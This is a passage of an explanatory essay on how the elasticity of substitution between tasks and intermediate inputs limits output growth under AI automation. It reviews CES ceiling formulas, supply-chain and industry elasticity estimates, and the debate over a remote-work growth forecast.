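# Complementarity among intermediate inputs and bottlenecks under AI automation

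## Elasticity, complements and bottlenecks in models of automation

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence will affect economic growth depend on how easily one input to production can replace another. A car plant that has run out of one electronic part cannot finish any cars, even if it has twice as many tyres as usual. A firm that installs heat pumps might use AI to write all its quotes, file its permits, book its visits and send its invoices at almost no cost, while people still carry the pumps into houses and connect them. If paperwork and fitting are needed in proportions as fixed as those of car parts, the firm will install no more pumps than before unless it hires more fitters. If it can use the cheap paperwork to save some of the fitters' time, output will rise, and forecasters then need to estimate by how much.

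The missing car part is an intermediate input, a good or service that one firm buys from another and uses up in production. Labour, machinery and land are factors of production, which supply services to the firm without being used up. A task is a unit of work, such as drawing up a quote or connecting a pump, that people or machines can do and that combines with other tasks to make the product. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, use a smartphone as their example. Its tasks include design, making the chip, battery and camera, assembly, quality control, inventory management and marketing, and each needs some factor to perform it. Assembly could be done by craft workers, low-skilled workers, people working with computerised equipment, or robots. The boundary between tasks and intermediate inputs is loose. Making the chip is a task, but a phone maker may instead buy the chip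 from a supplier as an intermediate input. Similarly, a firm that sends its invoicing to an outside bookkeeper turns a task into an intermediate input without changing the work.

### The CES function

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If fitters become 10 per cent more expensive relative to software, and a heat-pump firm responds by using 5 per cent more software per hour of fitting, σ is 0.5. At σ = 0, the firm keeps the same mix regardless of prices.

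Most models of automation put σ into a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a production function in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. With two inputs it is

Y = [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, R is the amount of work that machines can do and N is the amount of work that still needs people. It is convenient to choose units so that Y, R and N all start at 1. Then α is the share of total cost that goes to R at the start. The exponent ρ, the substitution parameter, carries the same information as σ in another form: ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

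As σ falls to zero, ρ goes to minus infinity and the function approaches fixed proportions, or Leontief production. Output then equals the smaller of R and N, as with car bodies and engines. Estimates from after the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake in Japan put purchased parts close to this case. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, Y = R^α × N^(1 − α), in which each input's share of cost stays constant whatever its price. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and output can grow without limit through increases in R alone. When σ is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, take capital and labour to be complements at present, or at best to be at the borderline of σ = 1.

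### The ceiling on output

Suppose σ is below one, N stays at 1 and R grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, R^ρ shrinks towards zero as R grows (at ρ = −1 it is simply 1/R). The first term in the brackets disappears and leaves Y = (1 − α)^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ equals σ/(σ − 1), the most that output can reach, as a multiple of its initial level, is

(1/(1 − α))^(σ/(1 − σ))

So the ceiling depends only on σ and on how much of total cost the abundant input accounted for before it became abundant.

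A pair of values to try comes from Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work*, an essay by a research group on what would happen if AI took over everything a person can do from home on a computer. Its author had the language model GPT-4o classify the job tasks in O*NET, the US database of occupations, and 34 per cent came out as remote. For σ the essay takes 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, borrowed from studies of food and other goods. With α = 0.34 and σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the ceiling is 1/0.66, about 1.5 times the initial output. (The essay itself arrives at a doubling of US GDP, because it also assumes that about half of the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.)

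| Amount of automated work (R) | Output (Y) | Automated work's share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 34% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.44 | 5% |
| 100 | 1.51 | 0.5% |
| unlimited | 1.52 | 0% |

A tenfold increase in automated work produces more than four-fifths of the gain, and the next ninety units add almost nothing.

The 34 per cent is a share of tasks. Using it as a share of cost assumes that remote tasks pay no better than others, but they probably do. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, which Epoch AI cites, found that the 37 per cent of US jobs that people can do at home account for about 46 per cent of wages. Using 0.46 in the formula raises the ceiling to 1.85.

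The choice of σ matters at least as much. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises similar illustrative calculations by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would add only a little to output. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones puts at half of all inputs, GDP would rise by 19 per cent. The formula gives the same figure when α = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. If σ were 0.5 instead, output would double.

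The ceiling formula also assumes that σ stays constant. Economists estimate σ from fairly modest changes in prices and quantities, but the formula applies that estimate to an input that grows a thousandfold. In a real economy, the overall elasticity is a kind of average across industries, some of which can easily replace people and some of which hardly can. As automated work gets cheaper, spending shifts towards industries where it is a poor replacement for people, and the average falls. An economy could therefore start with σ well above one and still reach a ceiling later.

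### Why the share of an abundant input shrinks

The last column of the table is an instance of Baumol's effect. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with rapid productivity growth often lose share of GDP to sectors with slow growth. In the CES function, a 1 per cent rise in R relative to N lowers the relative price of R by 1/σ per cent. At σ = 0.5 that is 2 per cent, so spending on R falls by about 1 per cent relative to spending on N, even though the firm uses more of R. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) express the same relation in terms of cost, with a task's share of spending proportional to its relative cost raised to the power 1 − σ. They also set σ at 0.5, so a task whose relative cost falls to a hundredth of its former level keeps a tenth of its former share.

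Computing is the usual illustration. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that a person takes about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a smartphone can do some 500 billion such multiplications in the same time. It attributes the small place of computers in the economy to the low price of the enormous amount of work they do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, while computing power kept multiplying.

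That fall is what one would expect with σ below one, but it comes from a single technology, and other historical cases went the other way. Epoch AI contrasts farming, now 1 to 2 per cent of US GDP, with British textiles in the Industrial Revolution. Powered looms and spinning machines made cloth production far more efficient, and the textile industry's share of the economy grew. For a time, people spent a larger part of their income on cloth as it became cheaper, which they did not do with food.

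### The task model

The model that economists now commonly use for AI goes back to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. In its simplest form, output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of goods, each made by people until someone works out how machines can make it. Zeira thought of these as intermediate goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones call them tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, but they see merit in both readings and alternate between them. The algebra is the same either way, which helps to explain why an elasticity measured on car parts can seem a natural choice for tasks such as paperwork and fitting.

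Zeira's version implies that the growth rate and capital's share of income should both keep rising as automation spreads, yet in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore replaced the Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so more of one task makes up only poorly for less of another. Machines and people are still perfect substitutes within an automated task, where one unit of capital does what one unit of labour did.

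Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines do, K the stock of capital and L the number of workers. If capital and labour spread evenly, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) workers. With A standing for the general level of technology, output is

Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the same two-input function, with machine tasks replacing R and human tasks replacing N. Adding machines to the tasks they already do still raises output only up to a limit, but the limit is higher because workers have moved from the automated tasks to the others.

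Extending automation to new tasks (raising β) raises output only if K/β is greater than L/(1 − β), that is, if there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task. Automation then shifts work from scarce labour to plentiful capital. Capital is spread over more tasks and labour over fewer, so in this model automation has the same effect as making workers more productive while reducing effective capital. Aghion and colleagues call this result surprising.

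How income divides depends on a race between these two changes. The ratio of capital's income to labour's is

(β/(1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

More automation raises the ratio. Because ρ is negative, the price of machine-made output falls faster than its quantity grows, so more capital per worker lowers the ratio. In one of the chapter's examples, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks done by people approaches zero, yet capital's share of income levels off at about a third and labour still earns about two-thirds. That outcome depends on the assumed pace of automation, which the authors say economists do not know enough to determine.

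Jones and Tonetti applied a version of the model to US data, letting the productivity of machines and of people differ from task to task. They estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined) between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. Better machines on a fixed list of tasks would have contributed little by themselves. But the calculation assumes that σ between tasks is well below one, so it shows how much complementarity would matter but provides no separate evidence that tasks are complements.

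Korinek and colleagues treat each performance of a task, such as one contract review, as a separate input. The elasticity of substitution between a review by AI and a review by a person is 0.5, the same as between reviewing contracts and any other work. In the basic model, the two reviews would be perfect substitutes.

The elasticity between tasks also differs from the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have estimated far more often. When wages rise, firms shift some borderline tasks from workers to machines. This makes capital and labour easier to substitute in the aggregate than tasks are. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the size of this effect depends on how many tasks are close to the borderline. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the capital–labour elasticity as an upper bound on σ, the elasticity between tasks.

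### Explosive growth

Explosive growth means that world output grows by more than 30 per cent a year, which would double it in less than three years. By comparison, average US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek define two stricter notions. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound over time, and in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Steady growth of 35 per cent a year would be explosive under the 30 per cent threshold but would not meet either of the stricter definitions.

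A ceiling on the level of output rules out lasting explosive growth, however fast AI improves. If the ceiling were 1.5 times present output, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would reach it in about nineteen months.

The ceiling disappears if σ is above one or if machines can do every task. Trammell and Korinek illustrate full replacement with Y = AK + BL, where A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year and B is the productivity of labour. Because machines build more machines, output grows exponentially through reinvestment alone, without any improvement in technology. If tasks are complements, even a few that still need humans keep output finite, although the ceiling rises as they become fewer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links and concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast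 majority of them.

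## What has been measured about substitution between intermediate inputs

Economists have measured how well firms replace one purchased input with another mainly by studying firms that suddenly lost part of their supplies in a disaster, and by tracking how whole industries shift their spending over many years as input prices change. The best-known study of each kind estimates an elasticity of substitution close to zero, and people who call production "near-Leontief" usually have these results in mind. Later estimates from the industry data are mostly higher and vary widely across industries.

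### Factories cut off by the 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month and did not return to trend until July, largely because of power cuts. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) studied the effects in the United States, focusing on the US affiliates of Japanese multinationals. Inputs from Japan made up 22 per cent of these affiliates' costs, compared with 1 per cent at other multinationals.

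US customs records show what each firm imports from day to day. There are no comparable monthly records of output, so each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico serve as a stand-in. The comparison group is other multinationals of similar size and in similar industries. At the worst point the affiliates' imports of intermediate inputs were down by about half, and they did not recover until October. Output fell by about as much and without delay, and in May it was 53 per cent below its earlier level. Carmakers' published monthly production figures provide a check on the stand-in. They show that output at Japanese-owned car plants in North America was almost 60 per cent below trend in May.

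An equal fall in output and in imported inputs points to an elasticity near zero. Imported inputs from all countries made up 35 per cent of the affiliates' costs. Suppose half of these inputs fail to arrive and the firm's other inputs stay the same. With the CES function, output falls by 22 per cent if σ is one, by 26 per cent if σ is 0.5, by 37 per cent if σ is 0.2, and by the full 50 per cent only if σ is zero.

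This calculation assumes that the firm's other inputs stayed the same. If a firm could lay off workers and cancel orders as soon as parts ran out, its output and all its inputs would fall together at any value of σ, and we could not learn anything about substitution from the data. Boehm and colleagues found that the affiliates did not significantly change their workforce, but they measured the number of people on the payroll, not hours worked. If plants cut shifts while they waited for parts, some of the lost output came from the lost hours, and σ could be higher than estimated. Boehm and colleagues think that plants had little room for such adjustments.

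They also fitted a production function with two levels. The lower level combines materials from Japan with all other materials, including American ones, and the upper level combines this bundle with labour and capital. They estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) at each level by comparing the six months before the earthquake with the six months after it. For the 105 Japanese affiliates, σ was 0.20 between Japanese and other materials (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43) and 0.03 between materials and the combination of labour and capital.

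The sample also included 445 other firms that bought inputs from Japan, and they substituted more easily than the affiliates. The elasticity between Japanese and other materials was 0.62 for non-Japanese multinationals and 0.42 for firms that were not multinationals. The affiliates' elasticity was probably lower partly because 86 per cent of their imported inputs came from within their own corporate group, compared with 22 per cent at other multinationals. Such parts often fit only one company's products and have no other supplier. But firms that were not multinationals had almost no trade within a corporate group, and their elasticity was still well below one, so specialised parts cannot fully explain the low elasticities. The car industry cannot fully explain them either, because among the affiliates σ between materials was 0.31 for vehicle makers and only 0.09 for the rest.

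For the affiliates, the estimated elasticity of 0.03 between materials and labour and capital combined is uncertain. Its confidence interval reaches 0.67, and the estimate rises to 0.24 when larger firms get more weight. For all 550 firms together, the estimate is 0.04 and far more precise. These estimates describe a few months in which the firms had no time to find new suppliers. Boehm and colleagues expect the low elasticity to hold for other disruptions of about that length.

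### Spending and prices in US industries

*How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (Atalay, 2017) estimated the elasticity, σ, from ordinary price changes. The method uses the same link between price and spending as Baumol's effect. When an input's relative price rises by 1 per cent, its share of spending changes by 1 − σ per cent. For example, furniture makers who need a fixed amount of wood for each chair spend a larger share on lumber when its price rises.

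Atalay applied this relation to 30 US industries between 1997 and 2013, using the government's annual tables of what each industry buys from every other. He plotted the most important input of each of four industries and found that its share of spending rose by an average of 0.85 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its relative price, which implies a σ of 0.15.

A simple comparison like this can mislead, because an improvement in how furniture makers work may change both what they buy and the prices being compared. Atalay therefore used price changes caused by US military spending. Some industries, such as the makers of ships, aircraft and tanks, sell a lot to the military, while others, such as petroleum refining, depend on it indirectly through their customers. When the defence budget grows, the prices of these industries' goods tend to rise for reasons unrelated to how other buyers produce.

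With this method, Atalay estimated σ between inputs from different industries at −0.13 and −0.11, each with a standard error of about 0.2. A negative σ makes no economic sense, because it would mean that firms use relatively more of an input when its price rises. The upper end of a 90 per cent confidence interval was about 0.2, which left a plausible range of 0 to about 0.2. Atalay chose 0.1, the middle of that range, for the rest of the paper. The price changes behind the estimates were mostly small. In three of the four industries he plotted, the relative price of the main input never moved by more than about 6 per cent in a year. In the fourth, electricity and gas utilities, it moved by up to about 30 per cent.

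Atalay also estimated how well purchased inputs as a whole substitute for labour and capital. He found elasticities of 0.84 and 0.88, with standard errors of about 0.4, so he could not rule out an elasticity of one. These estimates are much higher than the 0.03 that Boehm and colleagues found for the same pair, and there are at least two reasons to expect a gap. Atalay's industries had a year to respond to each price change, in normal conditions. An industry can also change its mix of inputs even if no single firm does, because customers can move their orders to firms that use less of the expensive input.

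Atalay mainly wanted to find out how much of the fluctuation in US output starts in individual industries. Industry-specific shocks explain 83 per cent of it with σ at 0.1, and 21 per cent with every elasticity set at one, as in most earlier models. The results differ because the output of steel mills, parts makers and car plants tends to rise and fall together. If carmakers can easily replace parts, a strike at the parts makers hardly affects them, and the joint movement must come from something that hits all industries at once, such as a rise in interest rates. If parts are nearly impossible to replace, trouble in one industry spreads to its customers, so separate shocks can produce the same pattern. The 83 per cent also depends on how easily consumers switch between products, and falls to 43 per cent if Atalay assumes that they switch very easily.

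Atalay points out that the effect of a small shock on GDP depends only on the affected industry's sales relative to the size of the economy, so the 83 per cent does not mean that a low σ makes each shock more harmful. Baqaee and Farhi showed in 2019 that σ begins to matter when shocks are large. Likewise, a small fall in the cost of one input raises output in proportion to that input's share of cost, and σ determines how quickly the gains shrink as the cost keeps falling.

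### Differences between industries

Atalay assumed that all industries share the same elasticity. Gosselin (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Sectoral Production and the Macro Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, dropped this assumption for 66 US industries and found that σ differs considerably between them. A revised version, *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin, 2026), extends the data to 2024 and accounts for firms also switching between domestic and imported goods.

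Gosselin compares an industry's inputs with one another within a single year. A change in a hospital's own productivity, for example, affects its purchases of food, drugs and electricity in the same proportion, so it drops out of the comparison. The elasticity is then estimated from how spending moved towards or away from the inputs whose prices rose most. This makes an instrument such as military spending unnecessary and the estimates much more precise. Assuming one elasticity for all industries, Gosselin obtains 0.29, with a standard error of 0.02. Atalay's method, applied to the same data, gives −0.40 with a standard error of 0.91. This estimate is so imprecise, because military spending predicts almost none of the yearly movement in prices, that it is compatible with both fixed proportions and an elasticity above one.

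When each industry has its own elasticity, 42 of the 66 lie above 0.29, and the median is about 0.42.

| Industry | σ between purchased inputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum and coal products | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Hospitals | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Truck transportation | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Construction | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Legal services | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Computer systems design | 0.85 | 0.22 |
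| Housing | 2.27 | 0.66 |

The shared estimate of 0.29 is lower than the median because the two industries that influence it most, oil and gas extraction and petroleum refining, both have an estimated σ of zero. They have the most influence because their spending shares move most. Using 0.29 for every industry therefore overstates how rigid most of them are. In Gosselin's model, a 25 per cent rise in the price of imported electronics raises car prices by 1.7 per cent with industry-specific elasticities and by 2.4 per cent with the shared estimate.

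Even so, the estimate is below one in 62 of the 66 industries, which indicates that their inputs are complements. Of the four exceptions, Gosselin considers three (housing, insurance and social assistance) a poor fit for any production function. Most of the housing industry's output, for instance, is the rent that official statistics assign to people who live in their own homes.

These estimates may still be too low. Gosselin's method works only if changes in an industry's need for an input do not also move that input's price. If many industries adopt equipment that requires more chips, they will spend a larger share on chips and may also raise the price, which looks the same in the data as an inability to substitute. Such changes in need do seem to occur. In the 2025 version, Gosselin attributes the unexplained shifts in spending shares to changes in each input's importance, and finds that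 they are correlated with patents.

The estimates for single industries are also uncertain. Gosselin compares them with those of Poirier and Vermandel, who divide the US economy into 32 industries and use a different statistical method. Their estimate of the elasticity shared by all industries is 0.22, close to Gosselin's. But they estimate the highest elasticity, 1.08, for petroleum and coal products, where Gosselin estimates zero.

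In *Flexibility and Frictions in Multisector Models*, Miranda-Pinto and Young (2019) found even larger differences. They kept Atalay's military-spending instrument, added past prices as further instruments, and estimated σ separately for 30 groups of industries. Between 1997 and 2007, the average elasticity between purchased inputs was 0.20 in manufacturing and close to zero in primary industries such as mining. In services it was 1.56, which would make purchased inputs substitutes. They left out the years of the financial crisis because a firm that cannot borrow to pay its suppliers buys less from them at any price, which distorts the estimates.

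Oil was just as influential in their data. When they imposed one elasticity on all industries for 1997 to 2014, they estimated it at 0.01. Excluding petroleum and coal products raised the estimate to 1.67. This second estimate is unreliable because the instruments failed a standard statistical test once the industry was excluded, but the estimate from simpler regressions without instruments also rose, from 0.33 to 0.63.

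The two sets of results conflict on services. Gosselin estimates elasticities of 0.05 for hospitals, 0.13 for hotels, and below one for most other services. His estimates deserve more weight here because they are more precise and do not depend on a weak instrument. He also notes that Miranda-Pinto and Young's 2022 article does not report elasticities between purchased inputs for individual industries, and that its model uses a single value for all industries.

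The published work concentrates on substitution between purchased inputs and the combination of labour and capital. In a version from the year before publication, Miranda-Pinto and Young (2021) report average elasticities of about 1.8 for industries far from the final consumer and 2.5 for industries close to it. Estimates of this elasticity range from 0.03 in the months after the earthquake to about 2, with Atalay's estimates of 0.8 to 0.9 in between. The evidence that inputs are used in nearly fixed proportions is much more consistent for different purchased goods than for purchased goods and a firm's own workers and equipment.

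Even the narrower range for purchased goods would change a forecast a lot. Suppose tasks combined in the same way as purchased inputs, and the automated ones accounted for 34 per cent of cost, as in the earlier example. Unlimited automated work could then raise output by at most 5 per cent with Atalay's elasticity of 0.1, 18 per cent with Gosselin's shared estimate of 0.29, and 35 per cent with the median of 0.42.

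### What each study identifies

| Study | Whose substitution | Between what | Time to adjust | Size of the change | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues | 105 US affiliates of Japanese firms | Japanese and other materials | Six months | Loss of about half of imported inputs at the worst point | 0.20 |
| Boehm and colleagues | The same affiliates | Materials and labour with capital | Six months | The same | 0.03 |
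| Atalay | 30 US industries, with one shared value | Goods and services from different industries | One year | Price changes of a few per cent, up to about 30 per cent for energy | −0.13 to −0.11; he uses 0.1 |
| Gosselin | 66 US industries, each separately | Goods and services from different industries | One year | Ordinary yearly price changes, 1997–2024 | 0 to 2.8, median about 0.42 |
| Miranda-Pinto and Young | 30 groups of US industries | Goods and services from different industries | One year | Ordinary yearly price changes, 1997–2007 | Averages of 1.56 in services, 0.20 in manufacturing, near zero in primary industries |

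None of these studies measures how firms respond when an input becomes hundreds of times cheaper. The earthquake made an input scarce, and the industry studies rely on modest price changes in both directions. Computing power became vastly cheaper over the years Gosselin covers, but his method measures how spending responds within each year to the average price of a whole industry's products. It would therefore miss most of what firms gradually learned to do with cheap computing.

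The studies also do not measure substitution between people and machines in the same task. Atalay, like Boehm and colleagues, merges labour and capital into a single input with a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes an elasticity of one between them. Gosselin's model has no capital. His elasticity of 0.46 for construction measures how builders substitute between purchases such as lumber and metal products, not whether a heat-pump firm can use software to save some of its fitters' time.

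## The argument from supply chains to automated tasks

Some participants in the debate over AI and growth use studies of purchased inputs to support a forecast. They expect tasks that still need people to hold back output much as a missing car part does, however cheap the automated tasks become. They usually make the point in a sentence or two, but in full it needs four premises:

1. Firms use purchased inputs in nearly fixed proportions.
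2. Automated and non-automated tasks combine in the same way as purchased inputs.
3. The elasticity stays low over the years that automation takes, even when automated work becomes hundreds of times more plentiful.
4. The supply of non-automated work cannot grow quickly.

The conclusion is that output stays under a low ceiling until machines can do almost every task.

For the heat-pump firm, this means that fitting and quotes are as hard to substitute for each other as pumps and copper pipe, that this will still be true in ten years, when quotes cost nothing, and that the firm will not find many more fitters.

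If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows from the ceiling formula. The next table uses σ = 0.1, the value Atalay chose for purchased inputs, and lets automated work grow without limit. In one column, no workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. In the second column, all of them move, and they are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already there. The table also treats each task's share of workers as equal to its share of cost.

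| Share of tasks automated | Highest output if nobody moves | Highest output if everybody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 13 |
| 99% | 1.7 | 170 |

Output can therefore rise substantially even when tasks are combined in nearly fixed proportions. If machines took over 90 per cent of tasks and all the displaced workers moved to the remaining 10 per cent, output could rise thirteenfold even with σ at 0.1. The claim that output stays low until almost every task is automated depends heavily on the assumption that workers cannot move between tasks.

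The argument also depends on every task being essential. In a CES function with σ below one, output falls to zero if any task goes undone, however minor. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work as computing power expands. Output then grows with computing power, even if people keep some of the supplementary work permanently. Such an economy could escape the ceiling while people still did many tasks.

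### A forecast for remote work

The supply-chain evidence came up in a 2025 exchange about Matthew Barnett's Epoch AI essay on remote work, the source of the example values of 34 per cent and 0.5 in the first section. Barnett considered values from 0.5 to 10 for σ between remote and in-person work. He supposed that AI would multiply the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. He estimated that ten billion of them would need computing power equal to about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips, which he thought the world could reach in the early 2030s.

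With half of the displaced workers moving to in-person tasks, US GDP roughly doubles at σ = 0.5. At σ = 10 it grows more than tenfold, and Barnett considers this more likely. Spread over a decade, a doubling means growth of about 7 per cent a year. A tenfold rise means about 26 per cent a year, which is still a little below the threshold for explosive growth. His formula gives these results for a wider set of elasticities:

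| σ between remote and in-person work | Output when remote work grows 100-fold | Output when remote work grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 130 |
| 4 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 31 | 300 |

Once σ is well above one, its exact value makes little difference to output. If remote work grows 100-fold, raising σ from 4 to 10 adds about a fifth to output, while raising it from 0.5 to 2 multiplies output by nine. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether σ is above or below one, and whether it stays there.

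Barnett had no direct estimate of the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work, so he looked for pairs of inputs that might resemble them. One pair was skilled and unskilled labour, since remote work is more mental than physical. A review of 682 estimates for that pair, from 72 studies, found that most lay between 1 and 3. It also found that researchers tended to publish the lower estimates, which suggests a true value nearer 4.

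The division between skilled and unskilled workers only loosely matches the division between remote and in-person tasks. Surgeons are highly skilled and work in person, while many call-centre workers need no degree and can work from home. As with capital and labour, the elasticity of substitution between groups of workers also includes the effect of moving tasks from one group to the other, so it can be high even if the tasks are strict complements.

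Barnett took his lower bound of 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution from economists' models of food and other goods. He expected few pairs of goods to be harder to substitute than these, since a starving person gains little from a refrigerator. A critic replied that the figure came from a study of inflation policy in developing countries, which had assumed values between 0.34 and 0.6 without solid estimates to support them. The critic also doubted that 0.5 was a lower bound, because estimates for purchased inputs are much lower.

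### The pandemic as a test

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from 2020, when roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work. US GDP fell by about 9 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Barnett reasoned that output would have collapsed if remote and in-person work were strong complements. He fitted the CES function to US data from 2008 onwards and obtained σ = 12.9. He warned against trusting the exact number, because the model was not robust and covered only one country, but he took the data to indicate a value far above one.

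This test is flawed because most people who went home kept doing the same tasks. In an economy that needs exactly one set of accounts for every wall, the elasticity of substitution between accounting and bricklaying is zero. If all the accountants start working from home while the bricklayers stay on site, the economy still produces as many accounts and walls as before. A researcher who counts remote and in-person workers will see a large shift from in-person to remote work with no loss of output, and will conclude that the two are almost perfect substitutes, even though no accounting has replaced any bricklaying.

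Barnett himself considers a similar explanation, that output held up because people could already do a large share of tasks remotely and usually went to the office for only a small gain in productivity. He argues that this would not change his conclusion, because a larger share of remote tasks also means more work for AI to take over. A larger share raises the ceiling on output but does not remove it. Suppose remote tasks account for 46 per cent of costs instead of 34, in line with the share of wages that goes to jobs people can do from home. With half of the displaced workers moving, output could then rise to at most 2.6 times its initial level at σ = 0.5, and 1.5 times at σ = 0.1. For a tenfold rise at σ = 0.5, remote tasks would have to account for 75 per cent of costs. A 46 per cent share would therefore allow Barnett's doubling if σ is 0.5, but not his preferred forecast.

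The critic raised two further problems, both of which would make σ look higher than it is. The tasks that went remote were the ones best suited to remote work, so the shift reveals little about tasks that stayed in person. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy in 2020, and Barnett's estimate does not separate the effect of that spending from the effect of substitution.

Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2020), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences*, estimated the elasticity between full days worked at home and full days worked at the office more formally. They built a model in which people choose where to live, whether to commute and how much space to rent, and fitted it to data on wages, occupations and home working. Their estimate is 3.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.002 to 6.105, well below Barnett's 12.9. They call home and office days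 complementary because the two are not perfect substitutes, but an elasticity of 3.6 makes them substitutes in the sense used here. The estimate covers only occupations that people can do from home, and it measures how well a day at home replaces a day at the office, not how well one occupation's work replaces another's.

Their model suggests another reason Barnett's figure may be too high. They expected full days worked at home to quadruple from the pre-pandemic level. To account for that rise, the productivity of home working relative to office working had to increase by 48 per cent for low-skilled workers and 82 per cent for high-skilled workers. They attribute this increase to everyone adopting the same tools at once. Barnett's function doesn't allow for such a change, so if remote work did become more productive in 2020, his method would wrongly count some of the improvement as easy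 substitution.

Evidence from US industries fits the idea that people did the same work in a different place. *Does Working from Home Boost Productivity Growth?* (Fernald, Goode and colleagues, 2024) compares growth in output per hour across industries that differ in how much work can be done from home. Since 2020, productivity growth has not fallen or risen more in the industries better suited to remote work than in the others.

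A more informative test would look at in-person work that stopped altogether. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) studied the first British lockdown with a day-by-day model of 55 industries that buy from one another. In May 2020, the researchers forecast that British GDP would fall by 21.5 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. It fell by 22.1 per cent.

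They later reran the model with six assumptions about how severely the lockdown restricted supply and five about how easily firms could do without an input. With fixed proportions for every input, the model predicted a fall of about 50 per cent under the two most severe restrictions, more than twice the real one. Under the mildest restrictions, which cut supply by an average of 3 per cent, fixed proportions made the predicted fall only 4 to 6 percentage points too large, while every more flexible assumption made it 8 to 12 points too small. A mild shock to a rigid economy can therefore produce a similar fall in GDP to a severe shock to a flexible one. Inferring an elasticity from that fall requires knowing how much work stopped, which a count of people working from home does not measure.

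Official tables list restaurants among the steel industry's suppliers, presumably because steelworkers eat in canteens and managers entertain clients. If steelmakers used every input in fixed proportions, closing restaurants would stop steel production. For the lockdown study, Pichler and colleagues therefore had industry analysts judge whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. Their forecast applied fixed proportions only to the inputs the analysts considered critical, such as iron and energy for steel, and ignored the rest. Its accuracy suggests that short-run rigidity comes from a limited set of critical inputs. However, the forecast did badly for vehicle manufacturing and air transport, and the researchers expected firms to manage without the non-critical inputs only for a limited time.

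### Accountants and bricklayers

Barnett's critic also made a theoretical objection, which would hold even if σ were about 10 today. The overall elasticity is a kind of average across industries, so it can fall as remote work expands. The critic built a small model to show how.

The critic's example has two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Both combine remote and in-person work, but the accountants use relatively more remote work. Consumers initially devote 34 per cent of their spending to accounting and 66 per cent to bricklaying. If remote work becomes cheaper, the economy can use more of it in two ways. Each firm can use more remote work per hour of in-person work, although this is almost impossible in the versions described here, which set the elasticity at 0.01. Consumers can also buy more accounting and less bricklaying, which they do very readily.

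The overall elasticity between remote and in-person work is a weighted average of the two:

σ = w × σ(consumers) + (1 − w) × σ(firms)

The weight w depends on how much the firms differ and on how consumers divide their spending:

w = c(1 − c)(a − b)² / [s(1 − s)]

Here c is accounting's share of consumer spending, a and b are the shares of remote work in the accountants' and bricklayers' costs, and s is remote work's share of costs in the whole economy. If the two firms used the same mix of work, w would be zero, because switching between their products would not change the mix. w also goes to zero as consumers move all their spending to one product, because they have nothing left to switch.

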